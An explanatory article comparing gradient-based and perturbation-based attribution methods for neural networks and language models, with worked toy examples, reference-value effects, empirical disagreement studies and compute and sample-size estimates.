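# Using Perturbation Experiments to Check Gradient-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

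## What do gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations measure?

A neural network uses millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Nobody can read the reason for a particular output directly off the weights. Attribution methods partly make up for this by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The two main kinds are gradient-based methods, which calculate how the output would respond to tiny changes in the input, and perturbation-based methods, which actually change the input, for example by deleting a word, and compare the network's new output with the original. A common view is that gradient-based methods are good for finding candidate explanations and perturbation-based methods are good for checking them.

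A neural network was trained on a standard collection of film reviews to label them as positive or negative. It labels one line from the collection, "a work of astonishing delicacy and force", as positive. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applied a gradient-based method to this line to find which words drove the label, and "astonishing" ranked highest. Most people would have guessed the same word, so it looks like a convincing explanation whether or not the network relied on it.

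### The model as a function, the gradient as a slope

Write the model as a function f(x). Here x is the list of numbers that encodes the review, and f(x) is a single number, the score for "positive". (With several classes, f is the score for one of them, usually before the last step that turns scores into probabilities.) An attribution is then a second list, φ₁ to φ_d, with one entry for each of the d parts of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the main methods into one notation, describe a target that most of them share:

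$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

An explanation method satisfies completeness when its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input x and its output for a reference input x′. The reference input represents "no information", such as a black image.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. In a linear model, raising a feature by one unit always changes the output by that feature's coefficient, so the coefficients explain the model. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but at any particular input it has a slope for each feature. This slope is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the value that the change in output divided by the change in xᵢ approaches as the change in xᵢ shrinks to zero.

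Backpropagation computes all of these slopes together. The software runs the network forward, then works back from the output layer by layer, multiplying the slopes of successive steps. Training uses the same procedure to determine how the weights should change, whereas attribution keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the input.

### Gradient-based methods

The plain gradient, or saliency, is the oldest of these methods for deep networks:

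$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Gradient-based explanations give a high score to parts of the input where a small change would change the output a lot. Some versions keep the gradient's sign. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies this method on the grounds that, close to a given image, the network behaves almost like a linear model whose coefficients are given by the gradient. This approximation is not guaranteed to hold further from the image.

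Text needs an extra step because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot change by a tiny amount. Language networks first replace each word with an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and backpropagation then computes a slope for each number. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, applied this method to a classifier of film reviews from the website IMDB. The network took in up to 400 words per review, with 50 numbers for each word, and reached 89.2% accuracy. Hechtlinger combined each word's 50 slopes into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares. The top phrases included "fantastic film total" and "ape was outstanding". In the second phrase, "ape" had the largest gradient. Hechtlinger explains that the network processed words in groups of three, so "ape" probably scored highly because of the two words after it.

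The length of a gradient has no sign, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word pushes the output towards "positive" or "negative". *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) compares this measure with adding up the slopes and with multiplying each slope by the embedding value before adding. All three share a limitation, because a slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word.

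Multiplying by the embedding value is an instance of gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if the feature xᵢ were set to zero and the slope stayed constant. The estimate is exact for a linear model without a constant term. In a neural network, the slope generally changes as xᵢ moves toward zero, and it can be close to zero at the real input even when the feature matters, which is called saturation.

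Integrated gradients deals with the changing slope by sampling it along the route. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it as

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the output with respect to each feature along a straight line from the reference input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The resulting scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the change in output. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores still add up correctly. For text, they use an all-zero embedding as the reference. It is not a valid sentence, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small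 embeddings, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for unimportance. Economists had derived the same formula decades earlier as a rule for dividing the cost of a joint project.

Comparisons often include several related methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences backwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards, using rules that keep the total constant from layer to layer. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at certain units during the backward pass.

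Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of small grids Aᵏ that record where various patterns occur. It averages the slope of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then computes the weighted sum Σₖ αₖAᵏ and sets negative values to zero. Software enlarges the resulting coarse heat map to the size of the image. The heat map's values do not add up to the network's output.

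### Perturbation-based methods

The simplest perturbation is to remove one part and see what happens. This is occlusion:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with part } p \text{ replaced by a reference value})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top answer became "tennis ball". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes the same method for text. The model runs on the full text, then again with one token (a word or piece of a word) removed or masked, and the drop in probability is that token's score. For the film review, one such run would use "a work of delicacy and force". The score measures the actual effect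 of losing one word while all the others stay, under one choice of replacement.

LIME removes parts in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the input by a list z of ones and zeros, one for each word, present or absent. LIME draws many such lists, runs the model on each mutilated text, and fits a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ to the outputs by minimising

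$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where f(z) is the model's output on the text that z describes. The weight π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original, and Ω penalises explanations with too many words in them. The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions: roughly, how much the presence of each word adds to the score among near-copies of this text.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism class.

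Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are words, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all d words. To compute the Shapley value of word i, we start with an empty review, put the words back one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes when word i is added. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

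An exact answer needs every subset of words, so in practice people estimate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, in which v(S) is the output one would expect knowing only the words in S. They proved that Shapley values are the only scores of the linear present-or-absent form that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Their estimator, Kernel SHAP, is essentially LIME with different weights and no penalty for complexity:

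$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where |z| is the number of words present. Fitted to every combination, it returns the exact Shapley values. The proof of uniqueness settles less than it may seem to, because it takes v as given. Somebody still has to decide what the model's output "without" a word means, and Sarpong and Commey regard this as often the most consequential choice in the whole procedure.

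A tiny model makes the definitions concrete. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, which can stand for two words that count only together. With zero as the reference, the formulas give:

| Method | Scores for the two words | Sum | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | 2 | Weights |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 2 | Weights |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | 1 | Weights |
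| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 2 | Runs only |
| LIME (all four combinations weighted equally, no penalty) | ½ and ½ | 1 | Runs only |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | 1 | Runs only |

The output rose from 0 to 1, so only the methods that score each word ½ divide up the actual change. The other three describe what happens when one word changes and the other stays fixed. In this example, whether a method divides up the change does not depend on whether it uses gradients or perturbations. If integrated gradients starts from the reference (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), its scores become 0 and 1, and neither these scores nor the earlier ones are wrong.

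### Jacobian Scopes: gradients for language models

A film classifier has one obvious output to explain. A language model, which predicts the next token of a text, produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, handle this by making the thing to explain an explicit choice. Let y be the list of numbers from which the model computes all its next-token probabilities, and let Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ be the table of slopes (the Jacobian) that links y to the embedding of input token t. Choose a direction v in the space of y. Then

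$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

is the largest shift along v that a tiny nudge of fixed size to token t could cause. One backward pass gives the score for every token.

The three Scope methods use different directions for v. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the score of a chosen next token, so its result is the length of that score's ordinary gradient, as in Hechtlinger's film classifier. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which the whole set of probabilities changes fastest, and Temperature Scope uses the one that makes the prediction more or less confident. In one demonstration on LLaMA-3.2, a small language model with public weights, Semantic Scope traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South".

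Liu and colleagues then checked the scores by perturbation. They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On passages from LAMBADA, a test of long-range context, Fisher and Temperature Scope both had a summary score of −1.32 with the smallest LLaMA model, where more negative means a bigger fall. Gradient times input scored −1.28, integrated gradients −1.10 and random choice −0.26. Both Scopes therefore did much better than chance, but gradient times input did nearly as well, and on the two Qwen models it did slightly better than Semantic Scope. The more interesting contribution is probably that the Scopes can explain something other than a single token's score. The paper's title calls the attributions "causal", but according to its limitations section, the scores hold in the linear neighbourhood of the input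 and are closer in spirit to integrated gradients than to direct intervention.

### What each family needs access to

Backpropagation requires the weights and a model whose steps have usable slopes, while perturbation requires only the ability to run the model. So Ribeiro and colleagues could explain random forests, which are collections of decision trees, with the same tool they used on neural networks, and an outsider can perturb a commercial model that is available only through an interface. Perturbation is much more informative when the model returns a numerical score and not just a label. If deleting "astonishing" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same, and someone who sees only labels would not see the drop.

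As Hechtlinger points out, one can also estimate a gradient without backpropagation by changing each input number slightly and rerunning the model. This works for pixels or measurements, but not for an interface that accepts only words, because nobody can type a slightly altered embedding.

### Faithful or plausible, screening or confirmation

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking explanations accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude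 that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since a method might be good enough for film reviews but poor for question answering.

Much of the early evidence for gradients was about plausibility rather than faithfulness. Hechtlinger called the top phrases "highly interpretable". Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that their results for a translation system "make intuitive sense". Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects in photographs, but a network can recognise an object partly from its background, and a faithful map would then highlight the background too.

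The other distinction is between two uses of an explanation, screening and confirmation. Screening means ranking many candidate causes with little computation to choose a few for closer testing. Confirmation means changing one candidate, named in advance, and measuring the effect. In an example of screening, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The method highlighted sensible phrases such as "how many" for numerical questions but also, unexpectedly, the name "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions. Few people would have thought to test "charles", but its effect is easy to test by replacing it with other names, keeping the rest of each question fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes.

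The Bau Lab notes recommend using saliency for quick exploration and token removal for validation. If attribution picks out "France" in "The capital of France is", the notes suggest changing it to "Italy" and checking that the answer becomes "Rome". The most harmful errors during exploration are false negatives, because a cause with a low score is never tested. Validation can also fail, because changing the input can itself disturb the model.

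Neither job is limited by definition to one family of methods. LIME is a perturbation method, and it found "Posting" without anyone specifying the word beforehand. Removal is also an imperfect check. The Bau Lab notes label it "ground truth" in their comparison of methods, but elsewhere warn that deleting tokens creates unnatural inputs on which the model may not behave normally.

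## Why can the two methods disagree about the same input?

A gradient describes tiny changes to the input, whereas deleting a word is a large one. Taylor's theorem, a standard result of calculus, relates the two. Suppose the input moves from x to x + δ, where δ lists the change in each feature. For a smooth function,

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H(\xi)\,\delta$$

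Here ∇f(x) is the list of slopes from backpropagation. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how each slope changes as each feature changes, and ξ is some point on the line between x and x + δ. The middle term, ∇f(x)·δ, is the change that the gradient predicts. The last term is the error in that prediction, which comes entirely from curvature. Halving δ halves the prediction but cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For a finite change, the error depends on how much the slopes vary between x and x + δ.

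Removal scores also have a description in terms of slopes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote occlusion with a zero reference as

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_{[x_i=\alpha x_i]}} d\alpha$$

where x with the subscript [xᵢ = v] means the input with feature i set to v and everything else unchanged. With a zero reference, then, gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients all multiply the feature's value by a slope. Gradient times input uses the slope at the real input. Occlusion uses the average slope as that one feature grows from zero while the others keep their real values, and integrated gradients uses the average slope as all the features grow together. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the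 three agree. In a neural network they can differ because they sample the slope in different places.

### Four small functions

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated saturation with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the plain gradient gives x a score of 0. But setting x to the reference value 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removal gives x a score of 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, and the average, ½, is multiplied by the change in x, which is 2. Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement that if an input and its reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this requirement. A film classifier that is already almost certain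 a review is positive could likewise have a tiny slope for the word that made it certain.

The two methods can disagree when two features are redundant, meaning that either one is enough. For example, the function f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) equals 1 if either input is 1. At (1, 1), the slope for x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 0, and by symmetry the slope for x₂ is also 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients moves both inputs together from 0 to 1. At the point α along this path, the slope for each input is 1 − α, which averages to ½, so each input gets an attribution of ½.

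If "astonishing" and "delicacy" were each enough to make the classifier call the review positive, deleting one word at a time would suggest that neither mattered. The gradient would give the same false negative. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, points out that explanations can agree closely and still all be wrong.

The earlier example, f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), is a conjunction, meaning that the output needs both features. Its single-removal scores add up to twice the change from removing both. The sum of such scores overstates the features' combined effect in a conjunction and understates it when the features are redundant.

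Gradients can also make a feature look far more important than it is. Take f = 0.01·sin(1000x). At x = 0 the slope is 0.01 × 1000 × cos(0) = 10, but the output always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so changing x from 0 can move the output by at most 0.01. Because x is already 0, removing the feature means setting x to some other reference value. With a reference of 1, removal and integrated gradients both give about −0.008, while the slope multiplied by the same change in x gives −10. The slope is still accurate for very small changes. For a move to x = 0.0001, the slope gives a change of 0.001, and the true change is 0.000998.

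| Function and input | Plain gradient | Single removal | Joint removal | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation, x = 2, reference 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy, (1, 1), reference (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Conjunction, (1, 1), reference (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Ripple, x = 0, reference 1 | 10 | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.008 |

With only one feature, single and joint removal are the same operation. Gradients and single removals disagree for saturation and for the ripple. They agree exactly for redundancy and conjunction, but adding the effects of the two features does not give the effect of removing both. Taylor's formula explains why. Both functions are straight lines in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, so curvature causes no error in a single removal. All the curvature is in the mixed second derivative, which matters only when both features change.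 For joint removal in the conjunction, the slopes give a change of −2, and the curvature term adds 1 to give the true change of −1. Under redundancy, the slopes give 0 and the curvature term gives the full change of −1.

One remedy is to compute the curvature as well. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, because a feature can have zero slope and still matter under a finite change. Curvature at the input fully corrects the scores for redundancy and conjunction, but it does not improve them for saturation at x = 2 or the ripple at x = 0, where the second derivative is also zero.

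The function log(1 + eᶻ), one of their own illustrations, has the same difficulty. It is almost flat when z is very negative. Moving from z = −10 to z = 0 raises it by about 0.69, but the slope and curvature at −10 together predict a rise of less than 0.003. The formula uses the curvature at ξ, a point between the two inputs, and calculations at the starting point, however extensive, are not guaranteed to reveal it.

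HETA uses curvature, but it also masks each token and measures how far the model's predictions shift, so it is partly a perturbation method. On LongRA, a test of long-range context, it scored 10.3 with the language model GPT-J, against 1.87 for integrated gradients. The scoring procedure also perturbs the input, which probably favours a method that includes masking. However, Pramanik and colleagues found that removing any one component, including the Hessian, lowered the scores.

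### Sensitivity is different from contribution

In the saturation example, both methods are correct but measure different things. The gradient is 0 because slightly increasing x would not change the output, while the perturbation result is 1 because removing x would lower the output.

The two methods can disagree even in a linear model, which has no curvature. Ancona and colleagues imagine two investments that produce a total capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. Putting 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second produces 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from the first. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But ranking the investments by slope would give the wrong order for how much each contributed to the total.

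*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, uses units to make the same distinction. A slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. Its example is the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0). The slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, so the output is sensitive only to x₁. But the output is 0 + 1, so all of it comes from cos(x₂).

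Sensitivity is the right quantity for some purposes. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial examples, which are inputs altered as little as possible to make a network fail. The gradient shows which small alterations would do the most damage. But someone who asks whether "astonishing" was responsible for a label usually wants to know how much the word contributed. Sensitivity doesn't measure that, though it can suggest where to look.

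### The choice of reference value

A contribution is always relative to something. Let f = x₁x₂ again, now at the input (3, 2), where the output is 6, and compare three references:

| Reference | Output at the reference | Single removals | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 6 and 3 | 4.5 and 1.5 |

With the reference (2, 0), setting x₁ to its reference value gives 2 × 2 = 4, a fall of 2, and setting x₂ to 0 gives a fall of 6. For integrated gradients, x₁ changes by 1 and its slope, which equals x₂, averages 1 along the path, so its score is 1. x₂ changes by 2 and its slope, which equals x₁, averages 2.5, so its score is 5. The model, the input and the total change in output are the same in every row, yet the features tie in one row, x₂ scores higher in another and x₁ scores higher in the third. Switching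 from gradients to perturbations would not remove this dependence on the reference, because the ranking changes in the same way in both columns. The plain gradient, 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, needs no reference, but only because it doesn't compare the input with one where a feature is absent.

Integrated gradients and removal also give a score of zero to any feature that already equals its reference value. If the reference is a black image, a black pixel always scores zero, even when the network relies on the darkness of that region.

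Correlated features add another complication. Suppose that f = x₁, so the model ignores x₂, but that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, with an average of 0. At the input (1, 1), replacing x₁ with its average lowers the output by 1. Replacing it with its expected value given x₂ = 1 changes nothing, because that value is also 1. Shapley values that use this conditional replacement give each feature ½, even though the model ignores x₂. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of replacement agree only when the features are independent. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, traces disagreement to how a method masks features and how it handles interactions between them.

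Some models have a natural reference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Its mask token's embedding has come to represent "no information at this position", so integrated gradients can start from a state that appeared constantly in training. Most language models are instead trained to predict the next token and have no such state. For them, a zero embedding or a padding token is an unfamiliar input that they never learned to treat as missing information.

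The size of the removed part also matters. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes over a photograph, the scores concentrated on the main subject only with the bigger squares. This is probably because a network can often recognise an object even with a small patch missing.

With text, the choice between deleting tokens and replacing them can reverse a conclusion. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and measured how often these preserved a language model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. The explanation here came from attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier tokens. For Llama-3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top-ranked tokens did better in 86.4% of comparisons when the other tokens were deleted. When text from other examples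 replaced the other tokens, the rate fell to 42.6%, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, replacement text instead raised the rate from 71.3% to 91.8%. For the model Qwen on the sentence task, the two rates were almost identical (77.3% and 77.5%). Part of this variation may come from the unnatural inputs that deletion creates.

### Sensitivity-n: how many features to remove at once

Ancona and colleagues proposed a way to measure the difference between single and joint removal. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output from removing the whole set:

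$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_S=0]})$$

An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their attributions sum to the change in the model's output when those features are set to zero. Occlusion satisfies this for n = 1 by construction. Integrated gradients with a zero reference satisfies it when n is the total number of features, because the condition is then the same as completeness. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

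In the conjunction, removing either feature alone (n = 1) lowers the output by 1, so each feature's score would have to be 1. Removing both (n = 2) also lowers the output by 1, so the two scores would have to add up to 1. No formula that gives each feature a single score can meet both requirements, because one number per feature cannot record how features interact.

A method's summed scores can still come close to the real change in output, so Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the two matched. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features of each size, from one feature up to about 80% of them, and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the real change in output. They averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset. The networks classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

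Occlusion was best for very small sets of features, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many features. On Inception V3, the most complex image network in the study, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output. On film reviews, every method had nearly perfect correlations with a very shallow network. The network was close to linear, so each word contributed almost independently of its neighbours.

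In an image of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space inside the digit, and occlusion did not. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels in the order of each ranking. Removing the first few pixels had a larger effect with the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels the effect was larger with the integrated gradients ranking. They suggest that removing a single pixel from the middle matters little because its neighbours carry the same information, but removing many of them together does matter.

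These networks are small and old by current standards. The proof doesn't depend on their size, but the amount of disagreement varies with the model and the task, so it needs to be measured again on newer networks.

### How much the methods disagree in practice

Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This figure combines many pairs of methods, while more recent work compares gradient scores with the measured effects of removal.

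Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied two small language models that judged who was in the wrong in stories of personal conflict. In half the cases, the user first suggested that the story's author was to blame. They trained a small added module to edit the model's internal activity at each token so that the model responded as though the user had made the suggestion, or as though the user had not. They scored the edits with integrated gradients, then switched them off one at a time and measured the effect. For each response, they compared the five edits that had the largest scores to five random others.

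The median rank correlation between the two methods was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so integrated gradients added information beyond edit size, though less for the DeepSeek model. The choice of edits probably overstates the agreement, because it is easier to tell large effects from small ones than to order the small ones. Agreement was lower in a check that included every token in ten responses per model. These scores are for learned internal edits, and agreement on input words could be different.

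Im and colleagues tried a second backpropagation method, RelP, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation. Its correlations were only 0.18 and 0.16. They computed RelP's slopes with all the edits switched off, but started each removal with all of them switched on. If the slopes change a lot between those two states, as in the saturation example, we would expect low agreement, although RelP's altered backpropagation rules could also be responsible.

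Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used a test similar to Sensitivity-n. They removed random halves of the context and checked whether the summed scores of the remaining parts ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. Their method, AT2, learns from such removals how much weight to give each of a model's attention components. It predicted the effects of removal better than gradients did on all three language models tested.

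That result is weaker evidence against gradients than it looks. AT2 trains on the kind of removal that the test measures. The gradient score was just the gradient's length, with no sign and no multiplication by the input, so it measured sensitivity rather than the contribution the test was measuring. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that simple sums often predict the effects of removal well, so interactions as extreme as those in the toy functions are probably not typical when language models use a supplied text.

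Methods in the same family don't necessarily agree either. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods. For each pair of methods, they measured overlap as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Gradient times input and occlusion had an average overlap of 0.29, or about nine shared tokens out of 20. SHAP and occlusion, both perturbation methods, overlapped by 0.25, and SHAP and LIME by 0.31. They conclude that methods agree most within a family, but differences this small cannot support that conclusion with only five abstracts.

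Another reason for caution about the 0.29 is that the occlusion scores tracked changes in a probability, while gradient times input explained a logit, the raw score from which the model computes that probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that this choice matters even when the method stays the same. Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain the answers that the language model OLMoE-1B-7B gave to 120 questions. The rankings of prompt tokens for an answer token's logit and for its probability had a correlation of only 0.62. A prompt word that adds the same amount to every candidate token's logit raises the answer token's logit but leaves its probability unchanged. Some of the disagreement between the two methods may therefore arise because they were applied to different quantities.

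OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", and the selection can switch abruptly as the input changes. The switch makes the output jump, which cannot happen in a smooth function. Integrated gradients misses the jump because it does not appear in any slope. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the summed scores and the real change in output was 47% of that change. Holding the selection of experts fixed cut the gap to 17%.

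The rankings were still useful. Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, without holding the selection fixed, and this had a larger effect than random deletion in 91% of cases. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did.

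## Why is perturbation slow for discovery but affordable for confirmation?

One backward pass gives a slope for every token in a prompt, whereas one removal measures only the effect of that removal. The compute needed for perturbation therefore depends on the number of candidate causes. Testing one candidate takes very little, but testing every token in a long prompt can take hundreds of times as much compute as a gradient.

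### Counting forward passes

We can measure compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network over the prompt. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass for most layers, and its measurements on real networks agree. A gradient needs one of each, so it takes about as much compute as three forward passes. *Backward Pass*, a tutorial, explains that the factor of two arises because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the slopes of the weights and one for the slopes of the inputs. Attribution needs only the slopes of the inputs, so software that skips the slopes of the weights could bring the total closer to two forward passes.

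For prompts of 1,000 tokens, the counts are:

| Procedure | Forward passes for one prompt | For 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1,500 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 75,000 |
| Remove each token once | 1,001 | 500,500 |
| Remove each token and each pair | 500,501 | about 250 million |
| Remove every possible subset | about 10³⁰¹ | out of reach |
| Test one edit named in advance | 2 | 1,000 |

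The removal counts include one run on the unchanged prompt. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

Removing each token once takes about 330 times as much computation as one gradient. It takes less than seven times as much as integrated gradients, which needs a new gradient at every step along its path. For prompts of fewer than 149 tokens, removing each token once takes less computation than 50 steps of integrated gradients. If a language model processes text from left to right, software can also reuse computations between removals. Masking token 600, for example, leaves the computations for the first 599 tokens unchanged, and reusing such results saves about half the work on average.

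Perturbation suits confirmation because testing one named edit takes less compute than computing gradients. As the last row of the table shows, testing the edit on 500 prompts takes 1,000 forward passes, while computing a gradient for each prompt takes the equivalent of 1,500.

### How many responses does a test need?

These counts assume that one forward pass is enough to measure the output, as it is for a classifier's score or the probability of a fixed response. Many questions about language models concern how often something happens, such as refusing a request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an experimenter has to sample many responses to the same prompt and count. Sampling 30 responses to the original prompt and 30 to each version with one of its 1,000 tokens removed requires 30,030 responses, or about 15 million for 500 such prompts. Each response also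 takes longer than a forward pass, because the model generates it one token at a time.

Whether 30 responses are enough depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 20% of responses to the original prompt and 50% of responses to an edited one. A standard formula gives the number of responses n needed in each condition:

$$n = \frac{\left[z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

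Here p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.5 are the two rates, and p̄ = 0.35 is their average. The number z_α depends on how often the experimenter will accept a false positive, meaning an apparent effect that is really chance. For the usual 5%, it is 1.960. The number z_β depends on the power, the probability of detecting an effect that is really there. For 80% power, it is 0.842. Then

$$n = \frac{(1.960 \times 0.6745 + 0.842 \times 0.6403)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 38.5$$

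which rounds up to 39 responses per condition, or 78 for the whole experiment.

A search over 1,000 tokens needs a stricter threshold, because a 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives even if none of the tokens mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% per test and raises z_α to 4.056. The formula then gives 119.1, which rounds up to 120 responses per condition.

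| Candidates | Threshold per test | Responses per condition | Conditions | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 39 | 2 | 78 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 66 | 11 | 726 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 120 | 1,001 | 120,120 |

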